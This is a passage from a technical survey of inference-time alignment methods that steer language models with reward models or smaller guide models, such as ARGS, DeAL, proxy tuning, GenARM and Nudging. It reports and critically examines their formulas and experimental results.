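The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the same human comparisons as in Controlled Decoding's harder test. Khanov and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model starting from the fine-tuned model. The reward model matched the human choice on 74.58 per cent of validation pairs. They steered the fine-tuned model with λ = 1.5 and k = 10, which gave the best average reward on validation data, and limited replies to 128 tokens.

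Average reward rose from 5.73 with greedy decoding to 6.87 with ARGS-greedy, which the paper reports as a 19.56 per cent gain. The percentage has little meaning because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the gain to about 1 per cent. The 1.14-point difference is more informative. When two replies differ by that much, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 76 per cent of the time.

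But the reward model that measured this gain had also guided the decoding, so the higher score shows that the search worked but not that the replies were better. Khanov and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to rate pairs of replies to 300 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. ARGS won or tied in 64.33 per cent of cases against greedy decoding and 62 per cent against contrastive search, a decoding method that penalizes repetition, but only 55.33 per cent against nucleus sampling and 54.33 per cent against top-k sampling.

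These figures include ties as successes. ARGS lost to top-k sampling in 45.67 per cent of comparisons, so if more than about 9 per cent were ties, it lost more often than it won. Greedy decoding had the highest average reward of the four ordinary methods but did worst against ARGS in GPT-4's ratings. This suggests that much of ARGS's advantage over greedy decoding came from avoiding that method's faults, such as asking the same question twice.

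ARGS was sometimes repetitive too. In response to a question about winter gloves, it recommended leather ones and then generated seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also". On average, though, its replies repeated fewer phrases than those from greedy decoding and stayed about as close to the prompt's topic, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the prompt and reply. ARGS-stochastic produced much more varied wording, but its average reward was lower, at 6.56.

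The average reward rose with λ up to a point, then fell. The same reward model chose the tokens and scored the finished replies, so a disagreement between two scorers cannot explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large λ increases short-term reward but makes the response as a whole worse. The number of candidates, k, mattered much less, and results were similar for k = 10 and k = 40.

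In a smaller experiment, Khanov and colleagues steered OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using reward models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. The larger reward model scored all the output. ARGS beat greedy decoding even when the smaller reward model guided it, so the gain did not come only from exploiting errors specific to the scorer. However, both reward models learned from the same comparisons and may share many errors.

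### Training the reward model on prefixes

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, developed a closely related method at about the same time. It also adds λ times a reward to the logits of the k most probable tokens and samples from the result. The difference lies in the training of the reward model, a copy of GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters. Instead of comparisons, it learns from texts that carry a human rating between 0 and 1, and it has to predict that rating from every prefix. For a text of T tokens with rating r, the loss is

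Σ_t t ( r_θ(y_≤t) − r )² / Σ_t t

Later prefixes get more weight, which makes sense because the first word of a comment reveals little about how toxic the comment is. In a 20-token text, the last prefix carries 9.5 per cent of the weight and the first carries 0.5 per cent.

This training rule is nearly the same as FUDGE's, and it produces something between a reward model and a value function. The model predicts the final rating, but it learns from endings that human commenters and reviewers wrote, not those the base model would write. The advantage is that a single reward model can steer any number of base models.

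Deng and Raffel's main test used GPT-2 Large as the base model and followed the set-up of DExperts, again with 25 continuations per prompt. They rescored the earlier methods with the 2023 version of Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, because its scores change over time. The unsteered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 25.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 5.5 per cent for GeDi and 2.1 per cent for DExperts. For Reward-Augmented Decoding with k = 20, the rate was 7.6 per cent at λ = 10 and 0.5 per cent at λ = 100.

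These values of λ are much larger than the 1.5 of ARGS, but they multiply rewards that lie between 0 and 1. At λ = 100, a predicted rating 0.01 higher than a rival's multiplies a candidate's probability relative to that rival by 2.7.

Fluency fell as λ grew. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when another language model, here GPT-2 XL, assigns the text a higher probability. Perplexity was 11.3 for the unsteered model, 13.7 at λ = 100 and 20.0 at λ = 300, where the variety of word pairs had also fallen noticeably. DExperts had a perplexity of 32.4, but part of the gap comes from the choice of k, since keeping only the 20 most probable tokens makes any text more predictable. With k = 50 and λ = 100, perplexity was 19.0 and the toxic rate 0.4 per cent, both still better than DExperts.

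The limit on candidates, k, had a clearer effect when the task was to continue negative openings in a positive tone. GPT-2 Large never did this unaided. At λ = 60, raising k from 20 to 50 increased the method's success rate from 53 to 64 per cent, but also increased perplexity from 25 to 39. With more candidates, the reward model could promote more positive words, including some that fitted the context badly.

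Reusing the reward model on a different family of base models worked less well. With LLaMA 65B, the toxic rate fell from 21.5 per cent to 8.1 per cent at λ = 100, still far above the 0.5 per cent for GPT-2 Large. Raising λ to 500 lowered the rate to 1.9 per cent but nearly tripled the perplexity. Deng and Raffel suspect that the problem is a mismatch between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-2 Large and the reward model share a tokenizer, but LLaMA's splits words differently, so the reward model receives token sequences unlike those in its training data. They suggest using a small model from the base model's family as the reward model. These results weaken the claim that a user can attach any reward model to any language model, at least for methods that score one token at a time.

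### Looking ahead before scoring

Another remedy is to keep the scorer unchanged and generate more tokens for each candidate before scoring it, as NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding did.

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) supports the extra step of lookahead. It used automatic measures of factual consistency as scorers to keep summaries true to the source article. Scoring the partial summary directly gave mixed results, with slight improvements on some measures. With lookahead, a search that optimized one measure also consistently raised the score on another. The gain on the other measure matters more, because the search did not directly optimize it.

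DeAL builds a general framework around lookahead. Huang and colleagues describe text generation as a search problem. A state is a sequence of tokens, and an action appends a chosen next token to it. The search ends at the end marker. The starting state is the prompt, which consists of the task instruction, an optional alignment instruction such as "in less than 10 words", and the input. The method includes rewriting the alignment instruction, because a better starting state leaves less for the search to do. Huang and colleagues chose the wording by hand.

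From there, each step works as follows:

1. The base model proposes its k most probable next tokens.
2. For each candidate, the base model continues greedily for l further tokens.
3. A heuristic h scores the extended text. It can be a programmed check, a reward model or a combination.
4. The decoder computes log π_ref(y_≤t | x) + λ h(x, y_≤t+l) for every candidate, keeps the token with the highest total and deletes the continuations.

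The first term is the log-probability of the whole response so far. The candidates differ only in their last token, so in a greedy search this term affects the choice only through that token's probability. If h is 1 when the extended text obeys a rule and 0 otherwise, a compliant candidate with probability 0.05 beats a non-compliant one with probability 0.6 whenever λ exceeds log 12, about 2.5. If no candidate complies, h is the same for all of them and the decoder follows the base model.

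Greedy lookahead gives a rougher forecast than a value function because it checks one continuation instead of averaging over many. A short lookahead also helps less with long responses. Thirty-two tokens can finish a one-sentence summary but not a page-long answer, so the reward model still has to score a fragment. With ten candidates and 32 tokens of lookahead, the base model also generates up to 320 tokens for each one it keeps. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low adoption of such methods to this extra computation.

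### DeAL and A\* search

Huang and colleagues describe their search agent as using A\*, a classic algorithm for finding the best path through a set of choices. A\* keeps a list of all the unfinished paths it has discovered and always extends the one with the highest sum of its score so far and an estimate of what the rest of the path can add. It can therefore return to a path it had set aside. If the estimate is never too low, a property called admissibility, the first finished path that A\* selects is the best one.

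DeAL's experiments meet neither condition for this guarantee. The decoder chooses one token at each step and never goes back. Its heuristic isn't admissible either, because it scores only the greedy continuation, and another ending might score much higher. Suppose two candidates are equally probable. The greedy continuation of the first earns a reward of 0.6 and that of the second 0.4, but the second could also lead to an ending worth 1. DeAL chooses the first and can no longer reach the better ending. A\* with an admissible estimate would have rated the second at 1 or more and explored it first.

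Keeping only k candidates per step removes further paths, possibly including the best one. A\*'s optimality guarantee therefore does not apply to DeAL, which has to be judged by its results. Lu and colleagues' term for their own earlier search, "A\*esque", better describes DeAL's relationship to A\*.

### Programmed checks: keywords and length

When a program can check the rule, the search doesn't rely on a reward model that could be wrong, so any failure comes from the search itself. In the first test in their 2024 preprint, Huang and colleagues prompted three small instruction-following models to write a sentence containing three to five given words, and every prompt stated this requirement. DeAL used ten candidates and a lookahead of 32 tokens, and h checked whether the extended text contained every given word in any grammatical form.

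The share of sentences with all the words rose from 62 to 80 per cent for Falcon-7B-instruct, from 71 to 85 per cent for MPT-7B-instruct, and from 30 to 51 per cent for the smaller Dolly-v2-3B. Dolly gained the most, but its score with search was still well below the other two models' scores without it.

In the second test, the model had to summarize news articles in at most ten words. Huang and colleagues selected 176 articles for which a person had written a summary that short, so the task was always possible. DeAL considered five candidates per step. Human annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its relevance from 1 to 5.

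| Model and method | Within 10 words | Faithful | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, limit in prompt | 16% | 79% | 4.21 |
| Falcon, DeAL, no limit in prompt | 44% | 48% | 4.15 |
| Falcon, DeAL and limit in prompt | 73% | 72% | 4.04 |
| MPT, limit in prompt | 3% | 86% | 4.66 |
| MPT, DeAL, no limit in prompt | 53% | 79% | 4.34 |
| MPT, DeAL and limit in prompt | 53% | 86% | 4.31 |

Prompting alone almost never worked for MPT, and search made a large difference to both models. But when the prompt omitted the length limit, Falcon's faithfulness dropped from 79 to 48 per cent. The models tend to write long summaries, and without an instruction to be brief, their five most probable tokens rarely begin a good short one, so the search enforces the limit by picking among poor options. Adding the limit to the prompt changed what the base model proposed and restored most of the lost faithfulness.

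The search can choose only among the base model's proposals, and a length check does not measure whether a summary is true. DeAL in its best form therefore depends on the base model's ability to follow instructions, even though its heuristic needs none. It also exceeded the length limit, which a program can check perfectly, in 27 per cent of Falcon's summaries and 47 per cent of MPT's. In many of those cases, probably none of the five continuations was short enough at key steps, so the heuristic gave the decoder no basis for choosing among them.

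Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of quality when they added DeAL to a prompt that stated the length limit, though relevance fell slightly for both models, as expected with shorter summaries. ChatGPT's ratings of the summaries agreed poorly with the human ones. It rated nearly all of them factual, including those from the setting where annotators found about half of Falcon's summaries unfaithful, so automatic evaluation alone would not have revealed the method's main drawback.

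### Learned rewards judged by people

To steer for helpfulness and harmlessness, Huang and colleagues trained three reward models with 125 million parameters each, one on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the helpfulness comparisons and one on both. They used each model separately to steer MPT-7B-instruct. Human annotators labelled the responses to prompts from HarmfulQ, which consists entirely of malicious questions, and from the two HH-RLHF test sets. The table gives the percentage of responses that the annotators judged harmless or helpful.

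| Method | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43 | 40 | 33 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63 | 43 | 60 |
| Beam search, then pick by harmlessness | 40 | 47 | 53 |
| Beam search, then pick by helpfulness | 37 | 40 | 57 |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100 | 57 | 23 |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20 | 37 | 77 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100 | 67 | 67 |

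These human judgments are better evidence than the average rewards reported for ARGS, because the judges played no part in the steering. They show that even a very small reward model can substantially change a much larger model's behaviour. They also show that steering for one quality can harm another. Steering for harmlessness made the model less helpful than it was without steering, and steering for helpfulness more than halved the share of harmless answers to malicious questions. The joint reward avoided both problems, and users can also combine the two separate rewards using their own weights.

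Picking a finished response by its reward did much worse than using the reward during generation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to well-aligned candidates becoming harder to find late in generation. However, beam search is an unfavourable test of choosing among finished responses, because its candidates often differ by only a few words. Best-of-N, which samples responses independently, would have been a stronger baseline.

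The samples were probably small, since every percentage in the table matches a whole number of responses out of 30, after rounding. If each cell did have 30 responses, the joint reward's lead over safety instructions in helpfulness, 67 to 60 per cent, is a difference of only two responses. The gap on HarmfulQ, 100 to 63 per cent, is large enough to take seriously even at that sample size.

In the conference version of *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) present the method as largely complementary to prompting and RLHF. The summarization results fit that description, since combining search with instructions worked better than using either alone.

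### Using the reward model to propose tokens

ARGS, Reward-Augmented Decoding and DeAL all choose among tokens that the base model already ranks highly. Gradient-guided reward optimization (GGRO), the method of *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, uses the reward model to suggest tokens as well. A reward model is a neural network, so a program can compute how its output would respond to small changes in its input. If the input represents the token at some position as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the current token c and a 0 for every other entry, the gradient g has one entry per vocabulary token. Replacing c with another token j changes the reward by approximately

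g_j − g_c

One backward pass through the reward model gives this estimate for the entire vocabulary, whereas ARGS has to evaluate its candidates individually. The estimate is rough. It describes tiny changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. An earlier method, SEA, used reward gradients to adjust the logits themselves, and often produced incoherent text. GGRO limits the damage by intervening rarely and checking the results:

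1. The base model writes normally while the decoder tracks the entropy of its next-token distribution.
2. When the entropy passes a threshold, the decoder inserts the token that the gradient favours most, called a nudging token.
3. The base model continues from there until the next point of high entropy, which completes a segment.
4. The decoder computes a new nudging token from the current segment and has the base model write the segment again. After several rounds, always fewer than ten, it keeps the version with the highest reward.

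(The paper's formula for the second step has a minus sign that, read literally, would select the token expected to lower the reward most. The surrounding explanation makes the opposite intention clear.)

An uncertainty threshold of 1.5 gave the best balance in tests on harmful prompts. If this is measured in nats, it equals the uncertainty of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens. At that threshold, nudging tokens made up 9.7 per cent of the output. The rule for choosing them contains no π_ref term, so GGRO can insert a token with very low probability under the base model. It can therefore produce text that ARGS and DeAL would never evaluate, but no KL penalty keeps the nudges close to the base model.

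The experiments used reward models that other researchers had already published, which makes them a fairer test of the original idea than most. They also included ARGS-greedy. They paired Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a strong reward model of the same size, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the helpfulness of responses to HH-RLHF prompts, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, measured accuracy.

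| Method | Helpfulness, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | Helpfulness, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 8.03 | 44.1% | 7.66 | 39.5% |
| ARGS-greedy | 8.12 | 51.4% | 8.09 | 37.3% |
| Best-of-N, N = 64 | 8.67 | 52.5% | 8.11 | 44.2% |
| GGRO | 8.75 | 54.0% | 8.11 | 44.6% |

With the stronger pair, ARGS raised accuracy by 7 percentage points but barely changed helpfulness. With the weaker pair, it raised helpfulness but lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered model. Best-of-N improved on the unsteered model in all four columns. In Hu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS scored far below the unsteered model on ordinary instructions. A downloaded reward model can evidently steer a decoder token by token without further training, but a user would need to test each combination of model, reward and task before relying on it.

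GGRO did at least as well as best-of-N in every column, though its margins on accuracy were close to the variation between repeated runs. Most of its accuracy gain over the unsteered model came from choosing among segments. With the gradient removed, GGRO samples several versions of each segment from the base model and keeps the best, much as blockwise decoding does. This raised accuracy from 44.1 to 52.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 84.0 to 93 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Adding the gradient raised it further, to 54.0 and 95 per cent. The gradient mattered much more when an attacker had already written a harmful opening for the model's answer. The base model's own continuations were then mostly bad, and removing the gradient raised the attack's success rate from 26 to 38 per cent.

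## Steering with a second language model's probabilities

Reward models are awkward to use for guiding token-by-token decoding, whereas a language model scores every possible next token of an unfinished text in one pass. Researchers who steer with a second language model therefore argue that the guide should be the same kind of model as the one it guides.

Developers often publish a model both before and after fine-tuning, so a suitable guide model may already exist. If fine-tuning mostly changes how a model answers rather than what it knows, a small model can guide how a large one answers while the large one supplies the knowledge.

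Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested part of this premise in *Nudging*. They looked at positions where a large aligned model's preferred token was outside its untuned counterpart's top three predictions, and checked whether that token was among a small aligned model's top three. For Llama 2, this was true at 65 to 83 per cent of positions, depending on the task. For the OLMo family, the range was only 38 to 47 per cent, so a small model is a much better stand-in for some large models than for others.

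### The difference between two models as a reward

Call the small fine-tuned model π_tuned and the same model before fine-tuning π_untuned. The decoder gives each candidate token v the score

log π_ref(v | prefix) + λ [ log π_tuned(v | prefix) − log π_untuned(v | prefix) ]

and applies softmax. DExperts used the same arithmetic with a non-toxic and a toxic model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived it from the tilted policy. Suppose fine-tuning optimized a reward r at strength λ₀, with π_untuned as the reference. As in DPO, solving the tilted-policy formula for λ₀ r gives the logarithm of π_tuned(y | x) / π_untuned(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Dropping that term leaves an implicit reward, which splits into a sum over tokens:

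ρ(x, y) = Σ_t [ log π_tuned(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_untuned(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Each term is the reward for one token. Using ρ as the large base model's reward one token at a time gives the decoder's score. At λ = 1, the large model receives the same adjustment that fine-tuning gave the small one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this works for any fine-tuned model, even one trained to imitate examples, because π_tuned is always the tilted version of π_untuned for the reward ρ.

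The per-token reward also contains a forecast. If π_tuned is exactly the tilted policy, the term for token v equals

log E[ exp(λ₀ r) | prefix, v ] − log E[ exp(λ₀ r) | prefix ]

where both averages run over the untuned small model's completions. The term is high when v improves the prospects of the finished response, much like a difference between two values in Controlled Decoding. But the forecast assumes that the small model writes the rest, and the large one may continue differently.

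Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. The large base model has the right facts but may answer with a year. The small tuned model answers with a place but doesn't know which one. With invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Base | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Per-token reward | Steered, λ = 1 | Steered, λ = 2 |
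|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Boston | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For "Paris" at λ = 1, the product is 0.35 × 0.38 / 0.20 = 0.665. Dividing by 0.82, the sum of the three products, gives a probability of 0.81. The base model's most likely answer is "1955" and the small tuned model's is "Boston", but the combination favours the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised the probabilities of both cities by the same factor, so Paris remains seven times as likely as Boston at any λ, as in the base model.

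The sum, 0.82 here, varies with the prefix, so choosing tokens one at a time this way only approximates the tilted policy over whole responses. The exception is when λ = 1 and the base model is π_untuned, because the formula then reduces to π_tuned and the sum is always 1.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used their method, emulated fine-tuning, partly to find out what models learn at each stage of training. They combined large base models with small tuned pairs, and small base models with large tuned pairs, in the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 judged the answers to everyday requests and to questions from a Reddit forum. A larger base model mainly improved factual accuracy. Combining one with a small tuned pair achieved nearly 70 per cent of the accuracy gain between a small fine-tuned model and a large one. Helpfulness depended more on the size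 of the tuned pair. This supports the idea that the two models contribute different things, but also means that a small tuned pair transfers less of the helpfulness that alignment aims for.

Dividing by a small probability can produce a large but unreliable adjustment. If the small untuned model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the small tuned model gives it 0.002, the adjustment multiplies the large model's probability for that token by twenty, even though both small models' probabilities are tiny and may be poorly estimated. Mitchell and colleagues tried adjusting only the small tuned model's most probable tokens, those that together made up 95 per cent of its probability. This reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter cut-offs increased them.

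In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same formula at λ = 1 as a practical substitute for tuning a large model. They used the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B to steer the 70B base model. The table shows the win rate against an older OpenAI model on open-ended instructions, accuracy on school mathematics problems, and how often answers to misleading questions were both true and informative.

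| Model | Instructions | Mathematics | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.7% | 9.6% | 53.9% |
| 7B chat, alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B base, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 79.6% |

Across five tests, proxy tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the 7B chat model alone closes about 76 per cent of the same gap. The larger chat model's advantage over the smaller one was greatest in mathematics, where proxy tuning recovered only about half of that advantage. On misleading questions, proxy tuning beat the 70B chat model, mainly because its answers were more often true.

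In programming, guiding a large model with a small specialized one worked about as well as using the small model alone. A 7B model specialized in Python solved 68.9 per cent of problems in one benchmark and 53.6 per cent in another. Using it to guide the 70B base model gave 70.7 and 50.6 per cent, while a directly tuned 70B model reached 89.2 and 67.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining does not help a model that has already specialized.

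### Adjusting a model that is already aligned

The formula is also useful when the tuned model is as large as the base model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (DeRa), address the choice of KL penalty during fine-tuning. Developers usually try several penalties and train a new model for each. DeRa starts from one aligned model and its reference, π_ref, and combines their logits:

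λ × (aligned logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference logits)

This is the same formula with π_ref in place of π_untuned. The decoder follows the reference model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. At λ = 2 it approximates a model trained with half the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that, over whole responses, ideal models trained with different penalties differ only in this mixing weight. The token-by-token version is again an approximation, but in summarization its results were generally close to those of retrained models, even at values of λ above 1. It also showed that a weaker penalty than the original gave better summaries.

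Very large values of λ make the output worse. When a PaLM 2 model was asked to rewrite a list of arguments without adding content, it invented claims at λ = 0.011 and completed the task correctly at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. DeRa doubles decoding time and memory, so Liu and colleagues also suggest using it to find a good penalty and then retraining once at that value.

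Alignment-Aware Decoding pushes the same difference much further. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, observe that even a perfect tilted policy can prefer the worse of two responses if the reference model strongly favoured it. They therefore remove the reference model's preference from the score. At each step, the decoder keeps the tokens whose probability under the DPO-trained model is at least a tenth of the most probable token's, and picks the one with the largest

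log π_DPO(v | prefix) − log π_SFT(v | prefix)

where π_SFT is the model just before DPO, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Suppose π_DPO gives three tokens 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and π_SFT gives them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.001. The ratios are 0.83, 2 and 40. The third token falls below the cut-off of 0.05, so the decoder picks the second, although the DPO model itself prefers the first. Among the tokens that pass the cut-off, this is what DeRa's formula would choose as λ grows without limit. The cut-off prevents the incoherence that such a λ would otherwise cause.

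In a study with 40 human raters and 502 comparisons, people preferred the method's answers to the DPO model's greedy answers 58.7 per cent of the time, and to answers from a version of emulated fine-tuning 70.8 per cent of the time. Gains over greedy decoding were usually larger with automatic judges, though with the smallest model, Qwen 0.6B, the method lost to greedy DPO on one of two AlpacaEval comparisons. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to PPO not preserving the relationship between the two models' probabilities that the method exploits.

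### GenARM's autoregressive reward model

The methods so far extract a reward from models that someone trained for another purpose. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a language model specifically to be the guide. They define the reward of a response as its log-probability under this guide, π_g:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_g(y_t | x, y_<t)

They call this an autoregressive reward model, because it scores a response token by token in the order of generation. Training uses ordinary comparisons between finished responses and the same Bradley-Terry loss as a normal reward model:

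−log σ( c Σ_t log π_g(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − c Σ_t log π_g(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t) )

where c is a fixed scale. With c = 0.1, log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred response and −60 for the rejected one give a scaled difference of 2. DPO's loss looks similar but measures each response's probability relative to a reference model. GenARM omits the reference, so decoding needs only one guide and not a tuned and untuned pair. The next token v then has a probability proportional to

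π_ref(v | prefix) π_g(v | prefix)^λ

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities does not limit what the guide can express. For any reward r, the logarithm of the distribution exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_z exp(r(x, z)) differs from r only by a term that depends on the prompt, so it implies the same preferences and the same tilted policy. However, the theorem concerns whole responses. The ideal guide's next-token probabilities give equal weight to every possible continuation, including ones the base model would never write, so they do not predict what the base model will do. Xu and colleagues start the guide from an existing language model, which in practice probably keeps it closer to realistic text.

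The main test of GenARM with a small guide used Tulu 2, a family of openly available models. A 7B guide steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. The two alternatives, ARGS and best-of-N with N = 16, used a conventional 7B reward model trained on the same comparisons as the guide. An automatic judge compared each method's answers to 805 prompts with those of the unsteered 7B model. GenARM beat both alternatives at every size, and at 70B it recovered more than 70 per cent of the improvement from DPO training.

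ARGS did badly on these longer answers. At its usual λ of 1.5 it produced gibberish, so Xu and colleagues reduced λ to 0.4, the largest value they found that avoided this. GenARM's results against best-of-N were mixed. When both methods were compared with GPT-4's answers instead of the 7B model's, best-of-N had a higher win rate than GenARM after the usual correction for answer length, but a lower one before it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N's shorter answers, which the correction rewards. In direct comparisons, GenARM beat best-of-N at all three sizes, with or without the correction, and it needed one response from the base model instead of best-of-N's 16.

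In *LLMdoctor* (2026), another 7B guide model outperformed earlier decoding-time methods on Tulu 2 models of the same three sizes. PARM and *UniARM* (2026) extend autoregressive reward models to several objectives.

### Access, vocabulary and training

| Method | Models that run for each token | Shared vocabulary | Training needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy tuning | Base model, small tuned model, small untuned model | Required | Fine-tuning of the small model |
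| DeRa | Reference model, aligned model | Normally automatic | Alignment of the full-size model |
| Alignment-Aware Decoding | DPO model, its version before DPO | Normally automatic | DPO on the full-size model |
| GenARM | Base model, guide | Required | Training of the guide on comparisons |

All these methods need next-token probabilities from the model they steer, and many commercial interfaces restrict access to those probabilities. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy tuning to GPT-3.5, the interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer. They could therefore steer only single-token answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering with a pair of small models, one of them further trained on news articles, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

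The models must share a vocabulary because the formula adds their scores for the same token, and model families split text differently. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for bytes, the units in which computers store text. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

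All of these methods still depend on training. Emulated fine-tuning, proxy tuning and GenARM train a smaller model instead, while DeRa and Alignment-Aware Decoding reuse a full-size model that someone has already aligned. Training the smaller model can be much faster. On the same four processors, Liu and colleagues needed 30 hours to fine-tune a 7B model for trivia questions and 459 hours to tune the 70B model, even with LoRA, which saves resources by training only small added matrices. But the tuned 70B model answered 75.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.7 per cent for proxy tuning. GenARM's guide took about as long to train as a conventional reward model of the same size, 12,162 seconds versus 11,722 in one test.

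### Calling the guide only when the base model is uncertain

Running the guide at every position may be unnecessary. Proxy tuning changed the base model's top-ranked token at only 14 to 25 per cent of positions, depending on the task. Fei and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty predicts most of these positions. Its most probable token had a probability below 0.5 at 11 per cent of positions, and these included over 80 per cent of the positions where alignment made a clear difference.

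Nudging lets the base model write until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model resumes. The two models exchange text, so they do not need the same vocabulary. With Llama 2, Nudging averaged 58.0 per cent over 11 benchmarks, compared with 53.2 per cent for proxy tuning. With Gemma 2, the averages were 70.9 and 61.2 per cent.

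Nudging uses whatever word the guide supplies. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examines what happens when the guide is unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B each guided three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 misleading questions from TruthfulQA. BlendIn is the paper's own method.

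| Guide and base | GSM8K: base alone | Nudging | BlendIn | TruthfulQA: base alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11 | 27 | 31 | 58 | 48 | 50 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama guiding Llama | 11 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32 | 54 | 56 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32 | 67 | 67 | 40 | 47 | 49 |

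Guidance helped all of these pairs in mathematics, but the choice of guide mattered greatly. On TruthfulQA, all three guides made the Llama base model worse. The Qwen guide also lowered the Qwen base model's scores on all six benchmarks in the study, so choosing a guide from the same family does not guarantee an improvement. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict whether guidance would help either.

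How often the guide intervened was a better warning sign. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20 per cent of the tokens tended to do worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad word puts the base model in an unfamiliar context, which makes it uncertain again and triggers another bad word. Limiting the guide to 15 per cent of tokens lowered the mathematics scores of all four pairs tested, because the limit blocks good suggestions along with bad ones.

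BlendIn instead mixes the two models' probabilities whenever the base model's top probability is below 0.4:

α π_guide(v | prefix) + (1 − α) π_ref(v | prefix)

The decoder picks the token with the highest score. The weight α is the guide's top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's top token is also plausible under the base model. Suppose the base model's top token has a probability of 0.35 and the guide's has 0.25, and each model gives the other's top token 0.05. Then α is about 0.42, the guide's token scores 0.13 and the base model's scores 0.22. Nudging would have inserted the guide's token, but BlendIn keeps the base model's. Because the rule measures confidence, it offers little protection against a guide that is confidently wrong.

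BlendIn improved only slightly on Nudging. It recovered part of the loss on TruthfulQA, but the Llama base model still scored lower with every guide than with none. On the full test sets, three pairs gained between 0 and 2 percentage points, within the margin of error. The largest claimed improvement, 50 per cent, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct out of 100 on a set of safety prompts. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that guides can do harm than that blending repairs the harm.

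Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, look at the guide's uncertainty instead of the base model's. Their guide, a network with only 4 million parameters, accepts or rejects each proposed token, but on most tokens it was close to guessing. They let it intervene only when it was relatively confident and the token was an informative word, which skipped about half of the interventions. Compared with constant guidance, this made answers to safety-related prompts more helpful in 14 of 15 tests across five base models. For the three Mistral models, however, the answers became less harmless in eight of nine tests, so some of the skipped interventions had been making answers safer.

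## Changing objectives and using feedback during generation

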